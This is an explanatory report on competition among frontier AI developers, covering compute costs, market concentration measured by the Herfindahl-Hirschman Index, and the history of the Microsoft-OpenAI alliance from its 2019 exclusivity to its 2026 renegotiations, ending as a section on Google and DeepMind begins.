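# Competition among frontier AI developers: cloud alliances, concentration and the case for a third major developer

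## Who builds frontier AI, what it takes, and how concentrated it is

A frontier developer is a company or institution that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. At the end of 2025, five American organisations had the most computing power for that work: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which began as Elon Musk's xAI and makes the Grok models. It is hard to say how many of them are independent. Three of the five are part of much larger companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate firms, but they rent nearly all their chips from much larger companies, some of which also own shares in them.

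People care about the number of frontier developers because it affects price and choice, and also because of safety, though they disagree about whether more developers would make AI safer. More rivals could lead to a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts its safety effort for fear that another will overtake it. They could also lead to a race to the top, if customers, staff or regulators reward the safest developer and the others have to keep up. Some of the evidence comes from safety frameworks, in which developers publish the tests and safeguards that apply at each level of capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

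### What a developer needs, and who can supply it

The largest need is compute: the chips, data centres and electricity that train AI models and then run them for users. Bengio and colleagues report that using more computing power in initial training still makes models better, as does using more when they answer. OpenAI's compute grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. In "H100-equivalents" (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit), Epoch AI puts the later figure at about 1.7 million, some seventeen times the 2023 level. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went on research and training, and the other half on serving users.

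*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer et al., 2025) lists other things that keep the field small. Training has a high fixed cost, so a developer needs capital long before it has customers. Good training data is getting scarcer, and companies bid against one another for the same researchers. Most users settle on one general-purpose assistant, so a specialist model that is better in some niche may never reach them. Most of the paper's authors work at Martian, a company that routes users' requests among many models, which gives them a commercial interest in finding the present market too concentrated, but the list itself is hard to dispute.

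A cloud provider, meaning a company that rents out compute and sells software on it, can supply most of what frontier AI development requires, starting with the compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and all but Meta run large cloud businesses. Cloud providers also have cash from older lines of business. Microsoft says it has spent more than $100 billion on OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost*. Only $13 billion of that was investment; the rest paid for building and running infrastructure, including new data centres.

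The same relationship gives the developer distribution, because the cloud provider can sell its models to businesses that already have an account with the provider. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes two ways of splitting the proceeds. Anthropic books the whole sale as its own revenue, pays for the compute and gives the cloud provider a share. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 percent of the sale, and the provider paid for the compute. This difference affects the revenue comparisons below. Researchers are the one input that nobody can rent by the hour, so a cloud provider has to hire them or ally itself with a company that already has them.

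In these arrangements, the cloud provider typically buys shares in the developer, which spends the money on renting that provider's computers. The provider counts the rent as revenue and keeps the shares. Suppliers further up the chain have started to do something similar. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports, based on the contracts behind Anthropic's stock market listing, that the chip company Broadcom will take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt instead of cash rent for chips.

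A developer and a large company have a single-partner alliance when the company provides most of the developer's money, compute and distribution, by contract or by ownership. The contract may include exclusivity, a term that bars one side from dealing with the other's rivals for a given product or service. Economists worry about hold-up in these alliances. Suppose a developer has spent two years fitting its training software to one provider's chips and its sales effort to that provider's customers. Little of that investment would carry over elsewhere, so the provider can demand a higher price at the next negotiation, up to the point at which the developer would do better to leave. The developer's outside option is what it would get by leaving, and the better that option is, the less the provider can extract. A provider that has built data centres for a single tenant faces the same risk from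 that tenant.

### From two pairs to five developers

In 2023 commentators often described the frontier as two pairs, Microsoft with OpenAI and Google with DeepMind. Microsoft supplied OpenAI with money and compute under a contract whose "AGI clause" tied Microsoft's rights to whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence. Google owned DeepMind outright. Musk, who founded xAI that year, argued that the field needed a "third horse". This description left out Anthropic, which was then small. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

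Two of the five have since gone public. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February 2026, raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. OpenAI was still private in October and likely to list in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic's backers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as Fortune (2026) noted, but their voting power does not match their investment. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, a separate trust elects a majority of the board, and business partners hold most of the non-voting shares.

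The last column of the table ranks the developers by Epoch AI's median estimates of the compute each one used. This ranking compares their resources, and one developer can get better results from its chips than another.

| Developer | Owner or control | Main compute suppliers | Large investors | Rank by compute used, December 2025 (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private company | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google | Microsoft, among others | 1st (1.74 million H100-equivalents) |
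| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent | Google's own data centres | Alphabet | 2nd (1.58 million) |
| Anthropic | Public company; co-founders hold most votes | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia | 3rd (1.19 million) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Meta's own data centres | Meta | 4th (1.00 million) |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX, a public company | SpaceX's own data centres | SpaceX's shareholders | 5th (0.62 million) |

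The ranking of the top developers by compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind has between about 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a wide range because outsiders cannot easily tell how Google divides its machines. Google holds around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, and splits it between DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers, which include Anthropic. So Google in effect decides how much capacity goes to its own developer and how much to a rival in which it owns shares. SpaceX is in a similar position, since it rents out capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres.

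The table includes no Chinese developers. They are small by revenue, with China's six leading AI firms earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. But they are the largest group by some other counts, discussed below.

### The price of entry

In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) added up what the biggest builders expect to spend in 2026 on data centres, chips and other capital investment. Amazon plans $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX up to $88 billion, a total of up to $828 billion. Two years earlier, the four largest of these spenders invested just over $200 billion between them (Goldman, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft was the only one of the five whose operations brought in more cash than it spent on capital investment.

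These totals overstate what a single new developer would need. Much of the capacity serves ordinary cloud customers and other products, and Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Developers' own spending on compute is a better guide. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Anthropic would have had to spend the second sum, about four fifths of the total, to stay at the frontier however many customers it had. Entry is so hard because a newcomer would have to cover that kind of cost with no revenue, while Anthropic had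 $16.28 billion of revenue in the same six months.

A newcomer would also have to commit to large future purchases of computing power. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases, and it owes much of that however little its customers use. Many of those customers can leave at short notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had raised $141 billion by the time it filed and still had $131 billion of it. The capital seems to have served more to convince suppliers that Anthropic can meet its commitments than to cover losses, though it could end up doing both.

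### How concentrated the field is

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. Take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Two equal firms score 50² + 50² = 5,000, and three equal firms score 3,333. Three firms with shares of 40, 40 and 20 percent score 1,600 + 1,600 + 400 = 3,600. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal firms that would produce it, which is 2.8 in this last case.

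United States antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023. Five equal firms score 2,000, so a market of equal firms needs at least six to fall below the threshold. Going from two equal firms to three would cut the score from 5,000 to about 3,333, a large drop that still leaves the market at nearly twice the threshold.

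The published figures for AI developers are far lower than any of these. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the AI supply chain with data as of July 2026, puts the index for producers of frontier models at about 490 in 2025, roughly what twenty firms with equal market shares would score. For cloud infrastructure it is 1,410. Neither market is highly concentrated by these figures, and Akimitsu concludes that the public debate about AI competition has focused on the wrong layer of the supply chain.

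The figure of 490 comes from counting released models, but other measures give different results. The last two rows below apply the formula to Epoch AI's compute estimates and to the revenue figures collected in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

| Basis of the count | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025 (Akimitsu) | about 490 | 20 |
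| Use through OpenRouter, July 2026 (Akimitsu) | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud infrastructure, 2025 (Akimitsu) | 1,410 | 7 |
| Compute used by the five developers above, December 2025 (from Epoch AI) | about 2,220 | 4.5 |
| Revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI alone, summer 2026 (from You and Bye) | about 5,280 | 1.9 |

A count of releases gives every model the same weight. If ten firms release ten models each, the index by releases is 1,000, even if one firm takes 91 percent of the revenue and the other nine take 1 percent each. The index by revenue would then be about 8,290. The real sample is somewhat similar. Of its 164 models for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68, but a few American companies earn nearly all the revenue that developers get from models. The OpenRouter figure has a different weakness, which is that it covers a single platform that passes requests on to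 many developers' models. Akimitsu warns that the platform's traffic is not a census of use. It excludes, for example, the use that businesses buy directly from OpenAI.

The two high figures also need discounting, because each treats a handful of firms as the whole market. Including other developers that use compute would lower the 2,220. The revenue figure is the less reliable of the two. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026 and OpenAI more than $40 billion by August. You and Bye cite an estimate of $175 billion for the entire generative AI industry in June, a total that was approaching $200 billion by late August. Against those totals, the two companies contribute roughly 1,450 to 1,900 points, before adding the squared shares of Google and others. Anthropic's revenue also includes the cloud providers' cut, so the split between the two companies is more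 even than it looks. Concentration by revenue seems to be near the 1,800 line if the market is all of generative AI, and well above it if the market is only frontier models sold by companies that do nothing else. Every other dedicated developer that You and Bye mention was earning less than $1 billion a year.

Concentration in capability is harder still to measure, because test scores can't be converted into market shares, but one can measure how far followers lag behind the leaders. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general capability index. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months in October. A four-month lag hardly matters to buyers who want a good, cheap model, so they have many options, but those who need the strongest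 model, for example to find software flaws before an attacker does, have only a few sellers to choose from.

Concentration is much clearer further up the supply chain. Akimitsu's index is 4,174 for the high-speed memory that AI chips use, 8,100 for the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor, and close to 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A single firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators. Google is a partial exception here, since about three quarters of its compute runs on chips it designed, while the other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Adding a third, fourth or fifth developer does not reduce concentration among these suppliers, because each new developer needs the same parts.

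The index also treats every firm as a separate competitor, although several of these firms own parts of one another. By Epoch AI's compute estimates, counting Google DeepMind and Anthropic as a single firm would raise the index from about 2,220 to about 3,220. The higher figure is too high because Google does not control Anthropic, but the lower one seems somewhat too low because Google is Anthropic's investor and cloud provider as well as its competitor. The right figure between the two depends on what the contracts allow each side to do.

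## Microsoft and OpenAI: how an exclusive alliance was made and undone

Outsiders can follow this alliance unusually closely because Microsoft and OpenAI have announced most of the changes to their contract since 2019. The evidence is mainly the companies' own summaries of the terms, Microsoft's filings, and May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to rent cloud computing only from Microsoft. By April 2026 it could buy and sell through any cloud provider, and Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in it. The revisions in between changed what each company could do without the other, which largely explains who conceded what.

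### An exclusive cloud, 2019 to 2023

In July 2019 OpenAI was a research organisation that needed a lot of money for computers. OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product to cover the cost "would mean changing our focus", so it took $1 billion from Microsoft instead. In return, OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider, through Azure, and agreed to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. In its announcement, OpenAI defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person.

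OpenAI also agreed to move its services to Azure, and the two companies planned to build new Azure supercomputing technology together (Microsoft, 2019). These commitments exposed both companies to hold-up, because OpenAI would fit its software to Azure and Microsoft would design machines around OpenAI's needs.

Before signing with Microsoft, OpenAI could have walked away fairly easily, by asking another cloud company for the money or by building a product after all. To leave afterwards, it would have had to move its software and find a new funder, and the exclusivity prevented it from lining up a second supplier first. Microsoft had less at stake. If the alliance had failed, Microsoft would have lost up to $1 billion and some engineering time, and it could have rented the machines to other customers.

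Microsoft then took an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 and invested $10 billion in 2023, according to GeekWire. *Microsoft Strengthens OpenAI Partnership with Further Investment* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2023) reported another $2 billion investment in 2021. Including Microsoft's initial $1 billion, its total investment was $13 billion.

The 2023 agreement provided for larger supercomputers and allowed each company to "independently commercialize" the resulting technology (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft could therefore put OpenAI's models into its own products, such as the Bing search engine, and compete with OpenAI for the same users. The investment did not give Microsoft control of OpenAI, which stressed that it was still a capped-profit company, one that limits what its investors can earn, and that a non-profit still governed it (OpenAI, 2023).

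By this time both companies had more to lose from a split. OpenAI had ChatGPT and could probably have found other funders, but Azure's exclusivity made it hard to turn to the most obvious ones, the rival cloud companies. Microsoft could keep selling the models it had licensed, but they would soon be out of date without new ones from OpenAI. The contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI without OpenAI until October 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

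### Hold-up: an illustration with invented numbers

A simple rule from bargaining theory shows how much these outside options can matter. Under it, each side gets what it would have got by walking away, and the two split the rest equally.

Suppose that working together gives the two companies 100 to divide. If they part, Microsoft gets 20 and OpenAI gets 10. An agreement is then worth 100 − 20 − 10 = 70 more than parting, and each side takes half of the 70:

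OpenAI: 10 + 35 = 45

Microsoft: 20 + 35 = 55

Now another cloud company makes OpenAI an offer worth 50. Staying together is worth only 100 − 20 − 50 = 30 more than parting, and the split becomes:

OpenAI: 50 + 15 = 65

Microsoft: 20 + 15 = 35

OpenAI has gained 20 without leaving, although the alliance produces no more than before. In general:

OpenAI's share = (joint gain + OpenAI's outside option − Microsoft's outside option) ÷ 2

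Hold-up follows from the same calculation when one party's alternatives get worse. Suppose OpenAI could have got 50 elsewhere before it moved its software to Azure, but only 10 afterwards. At the next negotiation its share falls from 65 to 45, even if it has done everything it promised.

A company that expects this may refuse to invest. Suppose Microsoft can spend 30 on a specialised supercomputer that raises the joint gain from 100 to 140. The two companies together would be 10 better off. But OpenAI would get half of the extra 40 in the next negotiation. Microsoft would then be spending 30 to get 20 back, so it would not build the machine.

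Exclusivity and a long licence address this problem by making it harder for OpenAI to leave, which assures Microsoft of a return. A funder can reasonably ask for such terms, and OpenAI might never have got its supercomputers without them, but they also weaken OpenAI in every later negotiation.

The exact figures depend on the equal-split rule. In some other bargaining models, an outside option matters only if it is better than what the party would get by staying. Two companies that divided 100 equally would then keep doing so if OpenAI's option rose from 10 to 50, and only an offer above 50 would change the deal. Nobody can measure the real outside options, but in both kinds of model a good enough rival offer shifts the terms in favour of the company that receives it.

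### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and both companies learned how good their alternatives to the alliance were. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later told the jury in Musk's case that Microsoft's agreements gave it broad access to OpenAI's technology but no operational control (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026). Microsoft therefore had no formal way to reverse the board's decision.

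Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from OpenAI's board after it dismissed Altman, and that he feared a mass departure once co-founder Greg Brockman decided to leave too. He called the board's handling of the affair "amateur city". He tried to hire both men, partly to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reported. By the morning after the dismissal, Microsoft had set up a subsidiary for them. It was prepared to take over the equity of any employees who followed, which one co-founder estimated would cost about $25 billion, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*. Altman returned to OpenAI after five days.

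Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us", California Insider reported. She said it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. The offer gave the staff a good alternative to staying at OpenAI. If they left, the board would have had little left to govern, so its alternative to reinstating Altman was very poor.

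Toner had an interest in attributing the board's defeat to outside pressure, and Nadella had an interest in presenting Microsoft as a supplier looking after its customers. But their accounts differ mostly about motive, and both include the offer. Nadella also acknowledged internal messages in which he vetoed some proposed board members and approved others. Microsoft seems to have had great influence in those days that no contract had given it. Competition authorities later examined whether this kind of influence amounted to control.

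The $25 billion was nearly twice the total that Microsoft had committed to OpenAI by then, so hiring everyone would have been an expensive solution, but few other companies could have made the offer. Staff who moved to Microsoft would have had the same machines and, under licence, OpenAI's models. Nadella had boasted that year that Microsoft had the people too, saying "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything".

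### What the AGI clause was for

The 2019 licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology, and the AGI clause grew out of that limit. OpenAI's stated mission was to ensure that AGI would benefit all of humanity, but a company with exclusive commercial rights to AGI could keep most of the gains for its shareholders. The limit let OpenAI take Microsoft's money for its early models without licensing AGI itself.

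Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might use this power to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft was worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

Microsoft had reason to worry, because the clause gave OpenAI a financial motive to declare AGI early. A declaration could free OpenAI from its obligations to Microsoft, and those obligations grew with OpenAI's success. Mawson (2026), in *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question*, puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at a fifth. That would be over $8 billion a year, since OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $40 billion by August 2026.

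The definition was also open to argument. The 2019 version required expert mastery of more fields than any one person has. Another of OpenAI's public definitions, as Fortune summarised it, required a system to do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. A model that answered expert questions in every science but couldn't complete a month-long project could meet the first definition and fail the second.

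The clause could benefit OpenAI even if it never declared AGI. As long as Microsoft thought a declaration possible, OpenAI had a better outside option and could negotiate better terms. The clause also made long-term investment riskier for Microsoft. On its April 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said that part of its capital spending was going to assets that would earn money over fifteen years or more. An investor in such assets will not want its rights to depend on a declaration that its partner can make at any time.

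The arrangement also harmed the public, though that harm is harder to assess. Whether AI has reached human level matters for safety and policy, and OpenAI is among the organisations best placed to know. But because so much money depended on the answer, outsiders would have had good reason to doubt what OpenAI said. Even a sincere declaration would have looked like a negotiating tactic, and Microsoft would have had a motive to dispute it however strong the evidence was.

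### October 2025: both companies loosen their ties

OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Microsoft's support for this is listed first in Microsoft's (2025) summary of the terms, so OpenAI presumably needed it. Microsoft ended up with about 27 percent of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, or ten times what it had committed. Without OpenAI's latest funding rounds, its share would have been 32.5 percent.

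OpenAI gained more freedom to work with other companies. Azure's original exclusivity had by then been reduced to a right of first refusal, which gave Microsoft the first chance to meet OpenAI's new computing needs. Microsoft now gave up that right too. OpenAI could develop some products with third parties and release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria. Its future consumer hardware fell outside Microsoft's licence.

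In exchange, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. This commitment partly replaced exclusivity, because OpenAI could now rent from anyone but had to spend that money on Azure whether or not it found a better price elsewhere. Even at $10 billion a quarter, Microsoft's total revenue from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI would take more than six years to meet the commitment.

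Microsoft gained a great deal on AGI. OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI on its own, because an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its exclusive rights, the revenue share and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods still depended on the panel, and the research access would end in 2030 at the latest. The companies defined "research" to exclude model weights, model architecture and the code that runs and adapts the models, so Microsoft kept its rights to all of those.

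Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, the resulting models would be subject to a compute threshold. That threshold was far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time, so it can hardly have constrained Microsoft in the short run.

Both companies' outside options therefore improved at the same time. In the invented example, if OpenAI's option rises from 10 to 40 and Microsoft's from 20 to 50, the split stays at 45 and 55, because it depends only on the difference between the two options. But the gain from staying together falls from 70 to 10. A contract like this can look balanced and still be fragile, because a modestly better outside offer to either side is enough to make leaving attractive.

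### Amazon's offer and the question of what an API is

Four months later, in February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, nearly four times Microsoft's total commitment (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon would pay $15 billion first and the other $35 billion once certain conditions were met. OpenAI expanded its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, by $100 billion over eight years. It also committed to using about two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Amazon was already a major investor in Anthropic.

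The deal strained the October terms, which gave Azure exclusivity for OpenAI's API products, including any that OpenAI developed with a third party. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. Only US national security customers could get OpenAI's API through other clouds. OpenAI's other products could run on any cloud.

OpenAI and Amazon planned to build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" and offer it on Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models. An ordinary API request is stateless, meaning it must contain everything the model needs, and the model retains nothing after answering. In the new environment, OpenAI's models would keep context, remember earlier work and operate across a customer's software tools.

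That left room for dispute about what Azure's exclusivity covered. On a narrow reading, an API product is a way of sending single requests to a model, so OpenAI could sell a system that manages memory and tools over a long project on any cloud. On a broad reading, an API product is anything that lets customers build software on OpenAI's models, so Amazon's service would be the kind of jointly developed product that the contract reserved for Azure. The broad reading fits the commercial purpose of the term better, because a customer who can build agents on AWS has much less reason to go to Azure. The narrow reading is closer to how programmers would usually define an API product, and the published summary does not establish which is correct.

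AWS also became the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of a second product, Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. Frontier was easier to classify than the first product. It looks more like a finished business application than an API, so OpenAI could plausibly sell it anywhere.

OpenAI was also taking on some of the same risks with Amazon that it had once taken with Microsoft. It gave Amazon an exclusive right of its own, and software tuned for Trainium will not run as well on other chips without further work. But OpenAI now had two large suppliers and could shift new work to one if the other tried to raise its price.

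### April 2026: the end of exclusivity

Two months after the Amazon deal, Microsoft and OpenAI removed the distinction between API products and other products. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same list of terms on 27 April. The table compares these terms with the earlier versions.

| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI may buy compute | At first only from Azure; later Microsoft had a right of first refusal | Anywhere, but with $250 billion more for Azure | Anywhere; Microsoft remains "primary cloud partner" |
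| Where OpenAI's products may run | Azure | API products on Azure, with an exception for US national security customers; others on any cloud | Any cloud, but on Azure first in most cases |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive | Exclusive until AGI; models and products to 2032 | Non-exclusive; models and products to 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Share of revenue | Same, until the panel verifies AGI | Same percentage to 2030, up to a total cap |
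| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI declares, an expert panel verifies | None of the announced terms depends on AGI |

Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) presented the change as OpenAI's doing. OpenAI did gain the most freedom, but it had already begun to use some of it. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, pointed out that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud, and that the amendment gave it Microsoft's official permission to sell everything there.

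In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft became more predictable, since they would run to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", although a cap limits how much Microsoft can earn from them if OpenAI grows very fast. Microsoft also remained a major shareholder, so it profits when sales through Amazon raise OpenAI's value.

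Exclusivity had probably lost much of its value to Microsoft. On the earnings call two days later, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand for Azure still exceeded capacity. A cloud provider with full data centres cannot serve many more customers, even if it keeps a product from its rivals. Enforcing the October terms would have cost Microsoft money and strained relations with its most important AI partner, for sales it might not have had the machines to fulfil.

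If either company walked away now, it would keep far more than it could have in 2023. OpenAI could expand with Amazon, Google or others, though it would still owe Microsoft its Azure commitment and the revenue share. Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models until 2032 and sell models from Anthropic and others alongside them. Azure's right to receive OpenAI's products first is weaker than exclusivity, and it lapses where Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what a product needs. The companies did not explain how that right fits with Amazon's exclusive distribution of Frontier.

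The removal of the AGI clause got less attention than the end of exclusivity, but it took away OpenAI's financial motive to declare AGI and Microsoft's motive to deny it. Investors in both companies no longer have to guess what a panel might decide.

In return, OpenAI gave up the idea behind the clause, which was its 2019 plan to sell the early technology and hold back AGI. Under the April terms, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, whatever those models can do, and OpenAI has announced no way to withhold a model because it is AGI. Most of this concession dates from October 2025, when Microsoft first obtained rights to models built after AGI. The April terms removed the remaining link between AGI and the end of Microsoft's exclusivity and income. The companies did not mention the expert panel or the safety guardrails for post-AGI models, so it is unclear whether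 either survives in the contract. An independent panel with access to OpenAI's systems and a duty to judge them might have been useful to the public, whatever its commercial purpose.

The clause would have been a weak protection in any case. It restrained one investor and did not require OpenAI to share the benefits of AGI with anyone else. The November 2023 crisis also suggests that if the board had invoked the clause against the wishes of OpenAI's staff and main supplier, it might have failed.

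### The dependence that remained

Microsoft reported its revenue from OpenAI for the first time in its *Form 10-K* (2026), filed in July 2026. That revenue was $24.1 billion in the year to June, including the revenue share. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion in unpaid bills, about three months of revenue at that year's average rate. Microsoft's stake had fallen to about 25 percent as OpenAI raised money from other investors. Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had committed.

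Bloomberg used the $24.1 billion figure to estimate that OpenAI accounts for around 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* explains the calculation. Microsoft rarely discloses the size of its AI business, but in April it reported an annual revenue rate of $37 billion and growth of 123 percent. Bloomberg assumed that this growth would continue and estimated full-year revenue of about $34 billion, of which $24.1 billion is about 71 percent.

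The estimate is rough. OpenAI's share would be 60 percent if the AI business brought in $40 billion and 80 percent if it brought in $30 billion. The estimate also depends on Microsoft counting everything it gets from OpenAI as AI revenue. But OpenAI's share would fall below half only if the AI business brought in more than $48 billion over the year, well above the rate it had reached three quarters of the way through. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that OpenAI accounted for more than half of the AI revenue, and 70 percent is a reasonable guess.

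Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, indicated in The Next Web that he would view the revenue more favourably if it came from services sold to OpenAI than if it reflected the benefit of Microsoft's own investment. The split can be roughly estimated from Microsoft's one-fifth share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI's revenue was still growing towards $40 billion a year when Microsoft's financial year ended, so that share was probably less than $8 billion for the year. That leaves at least $16 billion, or two thirds of the total, for cloud computing and other services. Sceptics such as the writer Ed Zitron reply that this is OpenAI's compute bill presented as growth, and that Microsoft would be left with empty data centres if OpenAI got into trouble.

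The size of the risk from empty data centres depends on how quickly other customers would fill them. As long as Azure has more demand than capacity, Microsoft could rent most of the machines to someone else, perhaps at a lower price. It would be much worse off if OpenAI ran into trouble during a general fall in demand for AI, because other providers would also have machines to spare.

The dependence has grown since. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of its revenue and more than it made from Xbox. The previous year's average was about $6 billion a quarter. In April Microsoft also had $627 billion of contracted commercial revenue still to come. That total had grown 99 percent in a year, or 26 percent excluding OpenAI, which implies that OpenAI accounted for at least $230 billion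 of it.

Microsoft has tried to diversify. It has invested $5 billion in Anthropic, and its coding assistant GitHub Copilot offers models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot. On the April call, Nadella said the number of customers using both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through Microsoft's AI platform, Foundry, had doubled in a quarter.

Microsoft also develops its own models under the name MAI. In April, Nadella presented MAI-Transcribe-1, which turns speech into text, and MAI-Image-2, which generates images. He called the first state of the art and the second one of the best in the world. Microsoft was already using both in its products, partly to reduce costs. Both are strong models that can replace OpenAI's for these tasks, but transcription and image generation are a small part of what customers want from a general-purpose model. Nadella also said that Microsoft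 adapts OpenAI's technology, as its licence allows, to make its assistants cheaper and more accurate.

In the summer of 2026, Jay Parikh, who runs Microsoft's CoreAI engineering group, told staff to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by default in GitHub Copilot for general coding work, The Next Web reported. He gave cost as the reason, saying that shifting work to OpenAI's models gets Microsoft "greater value from our token investment". Because Microsoft holds rights to those models, it can use them more cheaply than a competitor's. The same rights weaken its incentive to build a general-purpose replacement quickly, at least until closer to 2032.

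## Google and DeepMind: a developer owned by its cloud provider

Google bought DeepMind outright in 2014, so the two never had a contract like the one Microsoft and OpenAI kept rewriting. Press reports at the time put the price at $400 million to $650 million. DeepMind was then a four-year-old London laboratory that published research and sold almost nothing. Google paid for its large losses in the following years and wanted commercial results in return, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*.

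### How DeepMind lost its independence

DeepMind's founders made the sale conditional on an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. DeepMind declined to say who sat on the board, so outsiders could not judge whether it ever blocked any use of the technology.

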